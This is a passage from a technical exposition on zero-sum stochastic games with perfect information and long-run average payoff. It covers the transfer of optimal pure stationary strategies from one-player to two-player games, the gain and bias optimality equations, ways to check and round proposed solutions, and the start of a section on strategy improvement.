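| | 1 after both | 1 after L, 0 after R | 0 after L, 1 after R | 0 after both |
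|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **R** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns form the submatrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no saddle point. Each row has a minimum of 0 and each column has a maximum of 1. The full table does have one, at the 0 in row L and the last column. The value is 0, as it should be when Min moves last and can always choose 0.

The same problem occurs without absorbing states. Suppose that Min pays 1 or 0 once, the game then returns to Max's choice, and Max's move pays nothing. Every pair of strategies then leads to a single recurrent class, and the table is the same with each 1 replaced by $1/2$, so the middle columns still have no saddle point. Shapley's lemma gives a sufficient condition for a saddle point, but many perfect-information games do not meet it.

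The argument has another gap where it combines the solutions for different starting states. For each state $t$, Bakshi and Sinha take a pair of strategies that is optimal when play starts in $t$, and keep only the actions it prescribes in $t$. They claim in a lemma that the collected actions form a pair that is optimal from every state. This can be tested on a game with two states and one player, Max, who in each state can stay and earn 1 or move to the other state and earn 0.

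- Starting in state 1, it is optimal to move in state 1 and stay in state 2, because the average is 1.
- Starting in state 2, it is optimal to stay in state 1 and move in state 2, for the same reason.

With the state 1 action from the first strategy and the state 2 action from the second, Max moves in both states, and so alternates between them forever and earns 0.

At every stage of this play, Max is in a position worth 1, so the expected value of the position never falls, but Max never receives the reward. The proof through discounting rules this out. For $\beta<1$, staying is worth 1 and moving is worth only $\beta$, so a strategy that keeps postponing the reward cannot be optimal. Shapley's equation also holds in all states at once, so there is no need to combine solutions found for separate starting states.

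The theorem rests on Liggett and Lippman's proof, which these examples do not affect. The examples also do not refute Bakshi and Sinha's algorithm, whose termination depends on a separate conjecture.

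## Deriving the two-player result from one-player problems

The discounting proof relies on the average being a limit of discounted payoffs, so it does not help if, for example, Max wants to maximise the probability that the long-run average exceeds a target. For many such payoffs it is enough to study one-player games (MDPs), as Gimbert and Zielonka (2016) show in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*. Their result covers any rule for evaluating infinite sequences of rewards. If the player has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every one-player game with this payoff, whether that player is Max or Min, then both players have one in every two-player game with perfect information.

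The rule can be the expectation of a number computed from the rewards, or any consistent ranking of probability distributions over reward sequences. This covers the limiting average payoff, which is the lower limit of the expected average reward. Since every MDP with average payoff has an optimal pure stationary strategy, the theorem of Liggett and Lippman follows.

### The induction

The proof is by induction on the number of surplus actions,

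$$\sum_s\big(|A(s)|+|B(s)|-2\big).$$

If only one player has choices, the assumption about one-player games applies. Otherwise, Max has at least two actions in some state $\omega$. For each such action $x$, let $G_x$ be the same game with $x$ as Max's only action in $\omega$. $G_x$ has fewer surplus actions, so by induction it has a value $v_x$ and optimal pure stationary strategies $\sigma_x$ for Max and $\tau_x$ for Min.

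Max can guarantee $v_x$ by committing to $x$, but might do better by taking different actions on different visits to $\omega$, which none of the smaller games allows. Gimbert and Zielonka show that this gives Max no advantage, as follows.

1. Replace every state $s$ other than $\omega$ with copies $s_x$, one for each action $x$ in $\omega$. The label records what Max did on the last visit to $\omega$, so play can move between copies with different labels only by passing through $\omega$.
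2. Let Min play $\tau_x$ in the copies labelled $x$. This strategy is stationary in the enlarged game, although in the original game Min would have to remember Max's last action in $\omega$.
3. With Min's strategy fixed, the enlarged game has only one player. By assumption, Max has an optimal pure stationary strategy $\zeta$ in it. Let $e$ be the action that $\zeta$ takes in $\omega$.

Suppose play starts in $s_e$. Against Min's strategy, Max can do no better than $\zeta$. Since $\zeta$ always takes $e$ in $\omega$, play stays in the copies labelled $e$. Min uses $\tau_e$ there, so Max gets at most $v_e(s)$. If Max plays $\sigma_e$ in the original game, the game reduces to $G_e$, and Min cannot bring the payoff below $v_e(s)$. So $v_e$ is the value, and $\sigma_e$ is an optimal pure stationary strategy for Max.

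Min's strategy is also optimal, but it uses memory. Repeating the argument at a state where Min has a choice gives Min an optimal strategy that is pure and stationary. This strategy and Max's form an optimal pair, because each guarantees the value.

To see the steps at work, change the running example so that Max cannot stay in state 1. Instead of "stay", Max has the action "creep", which earns 2 and moves to state 2. The long-run averages are now:

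| | back | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **creep** | 1 | 4/3 |
| **go** | 4 | 10/3 |

In step 2, Min's best reply is "back" if Max has just played "creep" and "wait" if Max has just played "go". Max can't exploit this by alternating between the two actions. A round that starts with "go" earns 10 in 3 stages on average, and a round that starts with "creep" earns 2 in 2 stages, so alternating earns 12 in 5 stages, or 2.4 per stage. This is less than the 10/3 from always playing "go", so $e$ is "go" and the value is 10/3. If we split state 2 instead, Max plays "go" whatever Min did last, and Min's best reply is always to play "wait".

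### What the assumption has to cover

The enlarged game has more states than the original, so it is not enough to check the MDPs obtained by fixing one player's strategy in the original game. The proof works within any class of games that is closed under removing actions and splitting states. Deterministic games are closed under both operations, so for them it is enough to check deterministic one-player games.

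For games with random moves, the one-player games must include random moves too. Gimbert and Zielonka give an example by Florian Horn of a payoff that has optimal pure stationary strategies in every deterministic game but not in every game with random moves. Max wins if the reward 1 occurs at least once and the reward 2 never does. In one state, Max can either idle or try, and trying produces 1 or 2 with equal probability. Trying exactly once wins with probability 1/2, but it requires remembering whether one has tried. A stationary strategy either never tries or keeps trying until a 2 occurs, so it wins with probability 0. Gimbert had conjectured that a payoff with optimal pure stationary strategies in all deterministic one-player games also has them in all MDPs. *Continuous Positional Payoffs* (2020) disproves this, even for payoffs that depend continuously on the sequence of rewards.

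The assumption must also hold for both players. Gimbert and Kelmendi construct a payoff that is 0 if the play ends in the pattern $ab^2ab^4ab^6\cdots$ and 1 otherwise. In an MDP controlled by Max, every stationary strategy is optimal because it produces this pattern with probability 0. But in a two-player game where each player has a single choice between two actions, Min can complete the pattern against any pure stationary strategy, so Max has to randomise or use memory. The transfer theorem does not apply because Min needs unbounded memory to produce the pattern, even when playing alone.

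### A test for payoffs

It would be tedious to prove the one-player condition from scratch for each new payoff. In *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Gimbert showed in 2007 that two properties of the payoff are enough. Let $f$ assign a number to every infinite sequence of rewards. It is shift-invariant if a finite beginning never matters:

$$f(pu)=f(u)\qquad\text{for every finite } p \text{ and infinite } u.$$

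It is submixing if interleaving two sequences never gives more than the better of them:

$$f(w)\le\max\{f(u),f(v)\}\qquad\text{whenever } w \text{ is a shuffle of } u \text{ and } v.$$

A shuffle cuts $u$ and $v$ into finite blocks and takes blocks from each alternately, keeping the order within each sequence.

If $f$ has both properties, Max has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every MDP. *Submixing and Shift-Invariant Stochastic Games* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) extends this to two-player games, without assuming anything about games in which Min is the only player. For Min, the corresponding condition is the inverse-submixing inequality $f(w)\ge\min\{f(u),f(v)\}$.

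The idea is easiest to see in an MDP with one state where Max has two actions. A play that uses both actions infinitely often is a shuffle of two plays that use one action each, so by submixing its payoff is at most the larger of theirs. If Max uses one action only finitely often, we can discard the play up to that action's last use without changing the payoff, by shift-invariance, and what remains uses only the other action. The full proof has to extend this argument from single plays to expected payoffs, which Gimbert and Kelmendi do with martingales.

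### Checking the average payoff

Take first the upper limit of the averages. Adding a finite beginning changes the average over $n$ stages by an amount that tends to 0, so the payoff is shift-invariant. For submixing, suppose that the first $n$ terms of $w$ consist of $i$ terms of $u$ and $j=n-i$ terms of $v$. Writing $\operatorname{avg}_n$ for the average of the first $n$ terms,

$$\operatorname{avg}_n(w)=\frac in\operatorname{avg}_i(u)+\frac jn\operatorname{avg}_j(v).$$

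This is a weighted mean, so it is at most the larger of the two averages on the right. Both $i$ and $j$ tend to infinity with $n$, so the upper limit for $w$ is at most the larger of the upper limits for $u$ and $v$.

The lower limit is not submixing. Let $u$ and $v$ be opposite block schedules like those in Neyman's example, where exactly one of them has a 1 at every stage. Both have lower limit 0. But each pair in the shuffle $u_1v_1u_2v_2\cdots$ contains exactly one 1, so its average tends to 1/2. The lower limit does satisfy the inverse-submixing inequality, by the weighted mean above.

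So each convention passes the test for one player only. Gimbert and Zielonka point out a way round this, which is that under a pure stationary strategy in an MDP the averages converge and the two limits agree. Let $\bar r_N$ be the average reward over $N$ stages, and let $\sigma$ be a pure stationary strategy that is optimal for Max when the payoff is the upper limit. Then for every strategy $\pi$ of Max,

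$$\liminf_N\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r_N]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\limsup_N\bar r_N\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\limsup_N\bar r_N\big]\ =\ \lim_N\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\bar r_N].$$

The first inequality is a form of Fatou's lemma, which applies because the rewards are bounded. Hence $\sigma$ is also optimal for the limiting average payoff. The symmetric argument, starting from the lower limit, gives Min an optimal pure stationary strategy in every MDP. The transfer theorem then extends the result to two-player games, without using a discount factor at any step. The lower-limit payoff fails the submixing test, yet Max still has optimal pure stationary strategies for it.

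An increasing function of a submixing payoff is also submixing. As Gimbert and Kelmendi note, Max therefore has an optimal pure stationary strategy for maximising the probability that the average is positive. Maximising this probability can conflict with maximising the expected average. For example, earning 1 at every stage guarantees a positive average, whereas a fair coin toss between earning 0 for ever and earning 4 for ever has a higher expected average, 2, but only an even chance of a positive average.

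### A payoff that fails

Suppose each stage gives Max two rewards, and Max wins if both long-run averages are positive. In a game with one state, Max can choose the rewards $(3,-1)$ or $(-1,3)$. Repeating either choice forever makes one average negative, but alternating between them makes both averages 1. Max therefore has no optimal pure stationary strategy. The payoff is not submixing, because a shuffle of two losing plays wins.

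Optimal play can require much more memory. *Discounting the Past* (2021) studies a payoff that gives older rewards less weight and then takes a lower limit. This payoff is shift-invariant but not submixing. In one deterministic one-player game with this payoff, Min has only two pure stationary strategies but needs unbounded memory to play optimally.

### Stationary strategies that randomise

In the game with two averages, Max can also win with probability 1 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. This suggests a version of the transfer theorem for stationary strategies that may randomise, but the induction does not prove it. Step 3 fails because, if $\zeta$ randomises in $\omega$, play keeps moving between copies with different labels, and no single game $G_e$ describes it.

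Dantam and Mayr (2026) prove in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* that the result has counterexamples, so no other argument can establish it. One of their examples again requires several averages to be positive. In its smallest version, Min adds $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ to the total, Max then adds one of the same two vectors, and a bonus of $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ ends the round. Max wins by always cancelling Min's choice, but must remember that choice because the state does not record it. If Max uses a stationary strategy, Min can keep making a choice that Max cancels at most half the time, which makes one of the averages negative. With $2k$ averages, Max needs $2^k$ memory states in a deterministic game with $6k$ states, although a randomised stationary strategy is enough in every MDP.

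In their strongest example, no finite memory is enough. Let $X$ be a set of states. Max wins if one of two things happens:

- play eventually stays in $X$ for ever;
- play visits $X$ infinitely often, and the running total of the rewards does not tend to $-\infty$.

This objective is shift-invariant but neither submixing nor inverse-submixing. In every MDP, the player, whether Max or Min, has an optimal stationary strategy, possibly randomised. Max, for instance, never has to control the running total precisely, because a total with no downward drift does not tend to $-\infty$.

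Now take a deterministic game with two states. Min controls one, which is the only state in $X$, and every stage there adds −1 to the total. Max controls the other, where every stage adds +1. In each state, the player in control chooses whether to stay or move to the other.

Max can win for certain by counting. If the total is $-n$ when Max gains control, Max spends $n$ stages in that state, which brings the total to 0, and then hands control back. If Min eventually stays put forever, Max wins because play stays in $X$. Otherwise the total returns to 0 infinitely often.

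With finite memory, Max cannot match arbitrarily long stays by Min, even by randomising. Suppose Max always hands control back eventually. Since the memory is finite, Max's expected stay has an upper bound $K$, whatever the memory state at the start of the stay. If Min leaves with probability $1/(2K)$ at each stage, Min stays for $2K$ stages on average, so the total falls by at least $K$ per round on average and tends to $-\infty$. If Max instead keeps control for ever, play visits $X$ only finitely often, so Max wins with probability 0 in both cases.

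In the published proof, Min's probability of leaving is half the smallest positive probability with which Max leaves in any memory state. That is too large if Max uses memory to stay exactly ten stages. The smallest positive probability is then 1, Min stays two stages on average, and the total rises by 8 per round. Choosing Min's probability according to Max's expected stay, as above, avoids this problem.

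For this objective, both players could also avoid randomising in MDPs by using finite memory, but the amount of memory they need depends on the MDP. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) proves that the transfer does work if one fixed finite memory is enough for pure optimal play in all one-player games.

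## The optimality equations and how to check a proposed solution

Both players have optimal pure stationary strategies in a perfect-information game, so a proposed solution consists of a number $v(s)$ and an action for every state $s$. Comparing the proposed strategies with every other pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. We can check the proposal much faster by substituting it into a pair of equations or by solving two one-player problems.

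### Gain and bias

The equations need a bias as well as a gain for every state. The gain is the long-run average reward, and the bias is the total advantage or disadvantage of starting in that state, relative to that average. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) illustrates both with the rewards 10, 10, 5, 10, 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on. The gain is 4 because the rewards end up alternating between 5 and 3. From the fourth stage onwards, the total reward exceeds 4 times the number of stages by 19 and 20 alternately, so the bias is their average, 19.5.

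Only one player has a choice in each state, so write $r(s,a)$ and $p(t\mid s,a)$ for the reward and transitions when that player picks $a$. Let $C(s)$ be the set of that player's actions, and let opt stand for the maximum in Max's states and the minimum in Min's. The gain equation is

$$v(s)=\operatorname*{opt}_{a\in C(s)}\ \sum_t p(t\mid s,a)\,v(t).$$

Let $C_v(s)$ be the set of actions that attain this optimum. The bias equation is

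$$v(s)+h(s)=\operatorname*{opt}_{a\in C_v(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)\,h(t)\Big].$$

Both equations must hold in every state. The players compare actions by gain first and use rewards and biases only to break ties, because only a difference in gain has an effect on total payoff that grows with the length of play.

A solution always exists, and discounting shows where it comes from. For a small $\lambda=1-\beta$ the discounted value is a rational function of $\lambda$, so it has the form $v(s)+\lambda h(s)+\dots$, and Shapley's equation becomes

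$$v(s)+\lambda h(s)+\dots=\operatorname*{opt}_{a}\Big[\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)v(t)+\lambda\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)\big(h(t)-v(t)\big)\Big)+\dots\Big].$$

When $\lambda$ is small, an action must first optimise the term without $\lambda$, which gives the gain equation. The actions that tie satisfy $\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)v(t)=v(s)$, and comparing the coefficients of $\lambda$ for these actions gives the bias equation.

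Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues (2012), in *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff*, derive the same equations from a theorem of Kohlberg (1980) that does not involve discounting. The theorem gives vectors $v$ and $h$ such that, for every large $t$, if the rest of the game is worth $tv+h$, adding a stage at the front makes it worth exactly $(t+1)v+h$. For games with simultaneous choices, Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, credits Vrieze with a system of equations that characterises the games with optimal stationary strategies. Such a system has no solution for some games, including the Big Match.

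In the running example, the discounted values are $\tfrac{10}{3}+\tfrac{28}{9}\lambda+\dots$ in state 1 and $\tfrac{10}{3}-\tfrac{14}{9}\lambda+\dots$ in state 2. Adding the same constant to every bias leaves the equations unchanged, so we can subtract $28/9$ and take $h(1)=0$ and $h(2)=-14/3$. The gain is $10/3$ in both states, so every action satisfies the gain equation. That leaves four numbers to compute:

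| State | Action | Reward plus expected next bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Max) | stay | $1+0=1$ |
| 1 (Max) | go | $8-\tfrac{14}{3}=\tfrac{10}{3}$ |
| 2 (Min) | back | $0+0=0$ |
| 2 (Min) | wait | $1+\tfrac12\cdot0-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{14}{3}=-\tfrac43$ |

The maximum in state 1 is $10/3=v(1)+h(1)$, and the minimum in state 2 is $-4/3=v(2)+h(2)$. Both equations hold, and the optimal actions are "go" and "wait". Starting in state 1 instead of state 2 gives Max a one-time gain of $14/3$, however long the game lasts.

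### Why a solution proves optimality

Suppose $v$ and $h$ solve both equations, and each player always picks an action attaining the optimum in the bias equation. Then $v$ is the value and both strategies are optimal. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) proves this for a controller facing an adversarial nature, which chooses the transition probabilities after seeing the controller's action. If nature has finitely many choices, this is a perfect-information game, and the proof is short.

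For an action $a$ in state $s$, define

$$d(s,a)=\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)v(t)-v(s),\qquad e(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)h(t)-v(s)-h(s).$$

In Max's states, Max's strategy makes both numbers 0. In Min's states, $d\ge0$ for every action, because $v(s)$ is a minimum. If $d=0$, the action belongs to $C_v(s)$ and so $e\ge0$. If $d>0$, then $e$ may be negative, meaning Min does better in the short term but moves to a position with a higher gain for Max. There are finitely many actions, so some constant $L$ satisfies $e\ge -L\,d$ for all of them.

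Write $d_n$ and $e_n$ for the two numbers at stage $n$, and sum the definition of $e$ over $N$ stages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\Big]=\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb{E}[v(s_n)]+h(s_1)-\mathbb{E}[h(s_{N+1})]+\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb{E}[e_n].$$

Since $d\ge0$, the expected gain of the current state never falls below $v(s_1)$. The expected sum of the $d_n$ equals the total rise in expected gain, so it is at most $\operatorname{sp}(v)$, the difference between the largest and the smallest entry of $v$. Therefore

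$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\Big]\ \ge\ v(s_1)-\frac{\operatorname{sp}(h)+L\operatorname{sp}(v)}{N}$$

against every strategy of Min, including those with memory. This holds for every $N$, so it covers the lower and the upper limit of the averages alike. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that Min can hold Max to $v(s_1)$. In the running example $\operatorname{sp}(v)=0$ and $\operatorname{sp}(h)=14/3$, so the bound is $10/3-14/(3N)$, the same as the one from discounting.

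With infinitely many actions, $L$ may not exist. For instance, Min might be able to obtain $e=-x$ with $d=x^2$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Wang and Atia show that a solution still certifies the value in their model, where nature's sets of choices are closed. But some of these games have no solution $(v,h)$, even though the value exists and the controller has an optimal pure stationary strategy.

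### Why the gain equation is not enough

The gain equation contains no rewards, so every constant vector satisfies it. Even when the correct values of some states are known, the gain equation may leave the others undetermined. Consider this game:

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Max | exit | 3 now and for ever |
| A | Max | pass to B | 0 |
| B | Min | exit | 5 now and for ever |
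| B | Min | return to A | 0 |

The exits lead to two absorbing states with gains 3 and 5. The gain equation in the other states reads

$$v(A)=\max\{3,v(B)\},\qquad v(B)=\min\{5,v(A)\},$$

and any common number $c$ from 3 to 5 solves it.

If $3<c<5$, only passing and returning attain the optimum in the gain equation. The bias equation then requires $c+h(A)=h(B)$ and $c+h(B)=h(A)$. Adding the two gives $2c=0$, which is impossible. If $c=5$, exiting from B ties with returning, so the bias equation requires $5+h(A)=h(B)$ and $5+h(B)\le h(A)$, and adding these gives $10\le0$. That leaves $c=3$. Taking the bias of the absorbing state that pays 3 to be 0, the solution is $h(A)=0$ and $h(B)=-3$:

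$$3+h(A)=\max\{3,\,h(B)\},\qquad 3+h(B)=h(A).$$

Max should exit and Min should return. For a larger $c$, both players would pass the game back and forth between positions supposedly worth $c$, and Max would receive nothing.

The restriction to $C_v(s)$ in the bias equation is also necessary. In an example by Wang and Atia, Max can wait or gamble in a state, and both actions give a reward of 0. The gamble leads with probability 1/4 to a state that gives 1 for ever, with probability 1/4 to a state that gives 0 for ever, and otherwise back to the original state. Max's value in the original state is 1/2. But if the bias equation allowed all actions, a gain of 3/4 in that state would also satisfy both equations, with a bias of 3 in the state that gives 1 and 0 elsewhere. Only waiting would attain the maximum in the gain equation, since $3/4>5/8$, and only gambling would attain it in the bias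 equation, so no single action would attain both.

### When the value is the same in every state

If the value is a common number $c$, the gain equation holds automatically and every action attains its optimum. A single equation remains:

$$c+h(s)=\operatorname*{opt}_{a\in C(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)h(t)\Big].$$

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues note in *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games* (2022) that this equation has a solution exactly when the value is the same in every state. This is true of all unichain games and some multichain ones.

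Even a wrong $h$ gives bounds on the value. If we subtract $h(s)$ from the right-hand side in every state, the smallest result is a lower bound on the value from every starting state, and the largest is an upper bound. The proof sums over stages as before. In the running example, the rough guess $h=(0,-4.7)$ gives $3.3$ in state 1 and $-1.35+4.7=3.35$ in state 2, so the value lies between 3.3 and 3.35. If the value varies between states, the two bounds cannot be equal. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the best possible bounds are then the smallest and largest values across states, which are 3 and 5 in the exit example.

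A correct bias is never unique. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024) points out that adding a constant to a bias always gives another, and that every strategy read off from any bias is optimal. Biases can sometimes differ by more than a constant. In the exit example, the bias of the absorbing state that pays 5 can be any number, whatever the other biases are. Two correct solutions can therefore have different biases, although their gains must be the same.

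An optimal strategy need not attain the optimum in the bias equation. Suppose Max has two actions that lead to a state where the reward is 3 forever, one with a reward of 7 on the way and the other with none. Both actions are optimal for the long-run average, but only the first attains the maximum. Proposed actions that fail the bias equation may therefore still be optimal, and we need another check to find out.

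### Checking with two one-player problems

This check needs only the two proposed strategies, $f$ for Max and $g$ for Min.

1. Fix $f$ and solve the MDP that Min then faces. The result $u(s)$ is what $f$ guarantees Max.
2. Fix $g$ and solve the MDP that Max then faces. The result $w(s)$ is the most that Max can get against $g$.
3. Compare $u$ and $w$ in every state.

The value always lies between $u(s)$ and $w(s)$. If $u(s) = w(s)$ in every state, both strategies are optimal and the value is this common number. If they differ in some state, at least one of the strategies is not optimal, and it loses at most the difference compared with optimal play.

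Linear programming solves each MDP, an approach that Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, cover in their chapter on MDPs. For Max's problem, minimise $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to

$$v(s)\ge\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)v(t),\qquad v(s)+h(s)\ge r(s,a)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a)h(t)$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$, with Min's actions fixed by $g$. For Min's problem, maximise the sum and reverse the inequalities. Any $v$ that satisfies the constraints of Max's problem is an upper bound on what Max can earn, again by summing over stages, and the smallest such $v$ is the exact answer. The inequalities can cover all actions, without the restriction to $C_v(s)$. If an action has a lower gain than $v(s)$, adding a large multiple of $v$ to $h$ makes its second inequality true.

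For the running example, the gain constraints force $v(1)=v(2)=c$. Write $x=h(1)-h(2)$. If Max always goes, Min's problem is to find the largest $c$ with

$$c\le 8-x,\qquad c\le x,\qquad c\le 1+\tfrac{x}{2}.$$

The answer is $c=10/3$, at $x=14/3$. If Min always waits, Max's problem is to find the smallest $c$ with $c\ge1$, $c\ge8-x$ and $c\ge1+x/2$, which is also $10/3$. If the proposed solution had been "go" and "back" with a value of 4, the two answers would have been $10/3$ and 4.

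Linear programs of this size take little time to solve, even with thousands of states, so a strategy is a short proof of the payoff it guarantees, a fact that matters for the complexity of the problem. A single linear program of this form cannot solve for both players at once, because it would have to minimise for one and maximise for the other. Algorithms for solving the whole game use the same equations in a different way.

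### How mistakes show themselves

Computing the long-run payoff of the proposed pair from every state and checking that neither player gains by deviating for one stage is not enough, because this tests only the gain equation. In the running example, all four pairs pass this check because each has the same payoff from both states. In the exit example, suppose that Max passes and Min exits, for a payoff of 5. The payoff is still 5 if Min returns once and then goes back to exiting, but it is 0 if Min returns every time. Checking the bias equation or solving the two MDPs shows that this pair is not optimal.

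Another mistake is to check only the states and actions that occur when both players follow the proposal. Wang and Atia give an example in which Max can either take 0 forever or let Min choose between 0 and 1 forever. In the proposed solution, Max takes 0, and Min would choose 1 if given the choice. The payoff from the start is 0, which is correct, and Min's strategy is a best reply to Max's. But Min's strategy isn't optimal, because Max could get 1 against it by letting Min choose.

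Assuming that a multichain game has the same value from every state sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction. In the exit example, the single equation requires $c=3$ in one absorbing state and $c=5$ in the other. But the contradiction may not appear in a linear program. If Min always returns and we replace the vector $v$ in Max's program with one number $c$, the program has the solution $c=5$. This is the value from the best starting state, but Max can get only 3 from A. If Max always exits, Min's program with a single number gives 3, so solving both programs at least reveals a discrepancy.

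Because $C_v(s)$ depends on exact ties, rounding can make the check reject a correct solution. This happens in the exit example if a computer stores the gain of A and B as 3.000001, since exiting from A then no longer ties with passing. A large tolerance can instead make the check accept a wrong solution. If Wang and Atia's gamble is changed to return to the same state with probability 0.999 and otherwise lead to a payoff of 1 or 0 for ever with equal probability, the value is still 1/2. For the wrong gain of 3/4, gambling falls short of waiting by only 0.00025 in the gain equation, so a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would treat them as tied and accept 3/4. This requires a bias of 1,500, which is a warning sign. It is safer to solve the linear equations for the proposed pair in exact fractions and test the resulting solution.

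### From an approximate value to the exact one

Suppose all rewards are integers, after multiplying by a common denominator if necessary. In a deterministic game with $n$ states, the value is the average reward on a cycle of at most $n$ moves, so it is a fraction with denominator at most $n$. Two different such fractions are more than $1/n^2$ apart, so an approximation with an error of at most $1/(2n^2)$ determines the value. Akian and colleagues report a result of Zwick and Paterson that the discounted game gives an approximation accurate enough to round to the exact value if $1-\beta=1/(4n^3W)$, where $W$ is the largest absolute value of a reward.

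With random moves, let $M$ be a common denominator of all transition probabilities, and let $k$ be the number of states with a random transition. Allamigeon and colleagues use the bound

$$D=n\,M^{\min(k,\,n-1)}$$

on the denominator of the average reward in a recurrent class. One way to obtain it is the Markov chain tree theorem. The fraction of time spent in a state is proportional to a sum of products of transition probabilities, one product for each tree of transitions leading to that state. Each product has at most $\min(k,n-1)$ factors that are not 0 or 1, so multiplying by $M^{\min(k,n-1)}$ turns all the sums into integers. Each of these integers is at most $M^{\min(k,n-1)}$, so the $n$ of them add up to at most $D$, and their total is a common denominator.

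Two different fractions with denominators up to $D$ are more than $1/D^2$ apart when $D\ge2$. If the value is the same in every state, an interval of length at most $1/D^2$ containing the value has no other such fraction in it. In the running example $n=2$, $M=2$ and $k=1$, so $D=4$ and $1/D^2=0.0625$. A rough guess at the bias gave the interval from 3.3 to 3.35, which is shorter than this. The only fraction in it with a denominator of at most 4 is $10/3$, so the value is exactly $10/3$.

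When values differ between states, the bound $D$ covers only the highest and the lowest, because some recurrent class attains each of them. From other states, the value may be a mixture of several classes' averages, with a larger denominator. Suppose that a coin toss in the starting state leads to a cycle of five states or a cycle of seven, each with a single reward of 1 per round. The value is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac17\right)=\tfrac{6}{35},$$

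but $D=13\cdot2=26$, so rounding to a denominator of at most 26 gives a wrong answer. In such games, one can use the approximation to choose a pair of strategies, compute their payoffs exactly, and then check the pair with the two MDPs.

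## Computing a solution by strategy improvement

Strategy improvement starts with any pure stationary strategy for Max and repeatedly changes it to increase the payoff it guarantees. Operations researchers call it policy iteration, after a method that Howard published for MDPs in 1960. Each round solves a one-player problem for Min, then uses the resulting gain and bias to compare Max's actions. When no action can be improved, the gain and bias solve the optimality equations, which proves that the answer is correct.

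### The procedure

For a perfect-information game, the basic version is:

```
choose an action f(s) in every state s of Max
repeat
    fix f and solve Min's MDP:
        g = Min's best reply,  v = its gain,  h = its bias
    for every state s of Max:
        find the actions a with the largest  sum_t p(t|s,a) v(t)
        among these, find the largest        r(s,a) + sum_t p(t|s,a) h(t)
        if f(s) does not attain it, switch f(s) to an action that does
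until no action changes
return v, f, g
```

Min's reply must solve both the gain equation and the bias equation in Min's states, so if two replies have the same gain, Min takes the one with the lower bias.

The table shows strategy improvement on the running example, starting from "stay". The last two columns give the reward plus the expected bias of the next state for each of Max's actions, with the bias of state 1 set to 0.

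| Round | Max's strategy | Min's best reply | Gain | Bias of state 2 | stay | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | back | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | go | wait | 10/3 | −14/3 | 1 | 10/3 |

In the first round, both of Min's replies give an average of 1, but "back" saves Min a payment of 1 on the way to state 1. Going then looks much better for Max than staying, so Max switches. Min's best reply changes to "wait", but "go" is still the better action for Max, so the method stops with the value 10/3.

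Min's part of each round can use the same idea. Suppose Min first tries "back" again in round 2. The gain is then 4 and the bias of state 2 is −4. "Back" scores 0 and "wait" scores $1+\tfrac12(-4)=-1$, so Min switches to "wait", and no further change helps.

### Why a switch raises the guarantee

Suppose that Min's best reply to Max's old strategy gives the same gain $c$ from every state, and let $h$ be the bias. After Max has switched, let

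$$e(s)=r(s)+\sum_t p(t\mid s)h(t)-c-h(s),$$

where $r$ and $p$ belong to the actions that the players now use in $s$. In Max's states, $e$ is positive where Max has switched and 0 elsewhere. In Min's states, $e$ is at least 0 for every action, because $h$ came from a best reply. If the new pair leads to long-run fractions of time $\mu(s)$, averaging the equation over time makes the terms in $h$ cancel, and the new payoff is

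$$c+\sum_s\mu(s)\,e(s).$$

So no new reply by Min can push the payoff below $c$. In the running example, Max's switch to "go" has $e(1)=7-1=6$ and Min's switch to "wait" has $e(2)=\tfrac12$. The system spends a third of its time in state 1 and two thirds in state 2, so the payoff rises from 1 to $1+\tfrac13\cdot6+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{10}3$.

The payoff rises strictly if the system keeps returning to a state where Max has switched. In an irreducible game, the system keeps returning to every state, so the payoff rises in every round and no strategy repeats. A perfect-information game has finitely many pure stationary strategies, so the method stops.

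Hoffman and Karp (1966) introduced this two-player method for irreducible games, and they allowed simultaneous choices. Instead of picking a best action, Max solves the matrix game with entries

$$r(s,a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)\,h(t)$$

in each state and adopts an optimal mixed action. There are now infinitely many strategies, so the method may only approach the value. In the irreducible game with value $\sqrt3$, for example, it cannot stop if it starts from rational probabilities and solves each step exactly in rational numbers, since every payoff along the way is then rational.

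The running example is not irreducible, but the basic procedure works there because every pair of strategies keeps returning to state 1, the only state where Max can switch. For most deterministic games, the procedure is not guaranteed to work. A deterministic game is irreducible only if play runs through all its states in a single cycle whatever the players do.

### How careless switching can cycle

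In a multichain game, Max may switch actions in a state that the system soon leaves for good. The gain can then stay the same in every state, so the method has to measure progress by the bias. But the bias is not unique, so the method can cycle.

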